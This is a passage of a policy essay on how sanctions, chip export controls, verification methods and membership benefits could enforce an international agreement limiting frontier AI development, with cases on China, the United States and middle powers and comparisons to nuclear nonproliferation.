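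In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it can cut off foreign access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including businesses in allied countries. It restored foreign access to the more widely used model on 1 July. A country whose banks and cyber defenses relied on such models would feel their loss at once, whereas a trade ban takes time to have an effect.

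The episode also showed how such a step can harm the sender. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Each use of this power over AI gives other countries a reason to find another supplier, which reduces US leverage in later disputes.

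The target's prospects depend mostly on whether China joins the agreement. If China stayed out, it could rent the target computing power or sell it Huawei chips, although China has few to spare. If China and the United States enforced the limits together, other potential backers, such as Russia, could offer oil and diplomatic support but hardly any advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country would then need a couple of years to reach today's frontier, which would give sanctions some time to work.

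Nicholas Miller's theory fits this target well because the target's leaders depend on the sender and can see before they start how much they would lose. The theory fits less well if the country already has large data centers. The United Arab Emirates may now buy advanced chips without an American licence, and a government in that position could seize chips on its territory that belong to foreign companies. Refusing to sell it more chips would then do little to slow the project.

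### China

China's economy is roughly forty times as large as the one in the example, so a 5 percent loss would cost it about $1 trillion a year. But the countries imposing sanctions would have to give up an enormous amount of trade to inflict that loss, and China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare-earth metals.

American governments have avoided much smaller confrontations with China. The Treasury did not sanction China's large banks over Iran, and the Commerce Department has recently loosened its chip controls for the sake of trade. Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt a threat of far broader sanctions, so p would be low.

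The United States has also already carried out its most specific threat. It normally refuses to sell China its best chips, whatever China does about AI safety, so threatening to withhold them adds little. In the decision rule, q is already close to p. Belfield notes that his agreement would at least offer China a way to get the controls loosened, which the current controls do not.

China would need few backers because it could veto any UN sanctions, make some of its own chips, and buy energy from Russia. Chinese developers are also only months behind the American frontier, so their project could be much shorter than a middle power's. Allied chip controls could still make the project smaller and slower. But the threat of wider sanctions seems unlikely to keep China from starting, unless the countries threatening them were alarmed enough to accept a deep recession at home.

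### The United States

The usual financial sanctions do not work against the United States, because they work by interrupting payments that pass through New York. The United States could also veto UN sanctions. When it left the Iran deal in 2018, no government imposed sanctions on it, and European governments could not even keep their own companies trading with Iran.

American developers depend on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for chips and the equipment to make them. In principle, these three governments could stop the supply of new chips faster than a trade ban could damage the American economy. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection against their neighbors, and industries in all three countries would lose their most important customers. American companies also already hold most of the world's AI chips, so a cut-off would take time to have an effect.

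The European Union could close its market to American AI services with an import ban like the one Trager and colleagues propose. This might put real pressure on the companies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers have borrowed far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors' continued confidence. A company that lost its European customers might lobby for the agreement, much as American satellite makers once lobbied against missile sanctions that cost them business. But if the American government thought the project vital to national security, it could replace the lost revenue with public money.

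The most serious penalty would probably be that China resumed its own work. This would reduce B, since a lead is worth less if a rival soon closes it, though it would not directly cost the United States money. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. An American president might decide that this is too short to justify restarting the race, or that it is just long enough to win.

Scher and colleagues' draft would not solve this problem. Its Executive Council could call for sanctions only if the United States and China both agreed, so either country could block sanctions against itself. The five permanent members of the Security Council have the same power.

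### Harder or easier than nuclear weapons?

Unlike a bomb, a frontier AI system can be sold to millions of customers, and it also has military uses. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report by Anthropic that one of its models had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government that gave up such a system would disappoint its companies as well as its generals, so B is likely to be higher than it was for most nuclear programs, and the AI program is likely to have more supporters at home.

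International norms against building frontier AI are also weaker than those against building nuclear weapons. Almost every state has promised not to build nuclear weapons, so sanctions on a nuclear program can enforce a promise the target made. A state that trains a large AI model breaks no comparable promise. But norms can change. The United States considered helping France with its nuclear arsenal before it turned firmly against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

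Private companies do most frontier AI work, so sanctions on a country may miss the people who make the decisions. But these companies have foreign customers, investors and employees, which most nuclear weapons laboratories did not.

Software is also easy to copy. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Academic papers and free software spread the knowledge anyway, and the government largely dropped the controls by 2000. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 AI models that developers had trained above the draft agreement's proposed limit by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so the draft does not try to recall them and only limits how much more training they may receive. A state outside the agreement could shorten its project by starting from one of them.

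In other respects, AI might be easier to control, because a few firms make the chips and large data centers are conspicuous. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. Being able to find large sites helps inspectors only if dangerous systems continue to need them.

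The greatest potential advantage would be a coalition that included both the United States and China, whose trade weakened the sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The closest nuclear precedent is when the United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the spread of the bomb. The AI proposals assume such a coalition, but it doesn't exist yet, and Scher and colleagues say that neither government is ready to join one.

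They reply that governments' view of B would change with their view of the danger. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. A leader who believed it would probably kill everyone would give it a negative value and need no threat. Sanctions would then have to deter only the few leaders who disagreed. This argument is logically sound, but it makes the agreement depend mainly on persuading leaders of the danger, and sanctions would be least effective against those who thought the danger exaggerated and the benefits enormous.

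### Proving a violation

A coalition will not accept heavy losses to punish a violation that its members doubt occurred. The draft agreement makes violations easier to prove in one respect, because it treats any unauthorized training run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. Accusers would have to show how much computation a state had used, but not why. Iran, by contrast, was able to argue for years that its enrichment was peaceful.

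Governments would first have to agree on a limit for training computation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Any fixed limit would also become less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a run of 10^24 operations with about 4 × 10^22, which sixteen H100s could complete in roughly a month. The draft would therefore also ban research into more efficient training, but such research is even harder to detect than a hidden data center.

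Under the draft, a member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council then ordered an inspection, the member would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. A state outside the agreement would have made no such promise, so the coalition would have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages, records of chip sales and whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

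Secret intelligence can be effective when used privately, as the CIA's recording was with Libya. But the false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 gave governments a lasting reason to distrust intelligence they cannot check. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China each run an independent verification effort and share all the information the agreement's inspectors collect. The two countries might still disagree about what the information meant, especially if the accused state was friendly with one of them.

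Current chip controls are of limited help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they assume governments can verify who uses a chip and for what, but give them no way to do so. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks on the location, users and uses of chips that could be ready in about a year, and suggests that these could later help monitor an international agreement. One method, which Belfield also describes, is to send a chip a coded signal and time its reply, which usually takes longer if the chip has left its approved location. This could show that someone had moved the chip, but not what they were training on it.

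Trager and colleagues' plan needs less evidence of this kind, because a state would have to show that its regulators enforced the rules before it could trade freely. That would put the burden of proof on the state, as Resolution 687 did with Iraq. It would also carry the same risk, because a government that had hidden nothing might be unable to prove that it had no secret data center.

### Making membership worth having

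The proposals all offer members benefits as well. Scher and colleagues would let members keep buying and using AI chips under supervision. Trager and colleagues would have an international body share safe AI technology and monitor companies for countries that lack the expertise. They also cite evidence that treaties tied to trade and finance laws are the most likely to achieve their aims.

A benefit that stops when a state breaks the rules deters in the same way as a sanction, but it can act sooner. Suppose supervised access to chips and models is worth $10 billion a year to the country in the earlier example. If the coalition withdrew that access on the first day of the 24-month project, the country would lose $20 billion before completion. That is more than the $12.5 billion it would lose to sanctions, although the sanctions cost more than twice as much a year once they take effect.

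The comparison assumes that the coalition discovers the project immediately, and that the country would not get the same benefits by staying outside the agreement. Coe argued that France and Pakistan ignored American offers because they expected to get the benefits anyway. The same could happen with AI if suppliers kept selling chips to states outside the agreement, or if developers kept releasing models for anyone to download. The rules would have to make membership clearly better than staying outside, and suppliers would have to follow them even when a large customer objected. Scher and Thiergart suggest a shared list of restricted countries, with an international authority issuing the export licences, so that a refused buyer could not go to another supplier.

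Members must also believe that they will keep the benefits if they comply. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the coalition would withdraw a violator's access. If loyal members have no risk of losing access, the $20 billion adds $12 billion to the expected cost of cheating. If they have a 40 percent chance of losing it anyway, it adds only $4 billion. In the June 2026 episode, allied users lost access without having broken any rule, which showed the power of a threat but also weakened a future inducement. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access.

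Benefits can also help a state build what the agreement forbids, as Atoms for Peace did in South Africa. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. They therefore propose that chip sales between members would normally be approved, since chips age within a few years, but that sales of chipmaking machines would need the Executive Council's consent.

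The location of the chips presents a similar choice. If a member kept them in its own territory, no foreign government could cut off its access, but it could also keep them after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, where other members could confiscate it. That would strengthen the penalty for leaving but give a cautious government less reason to join.
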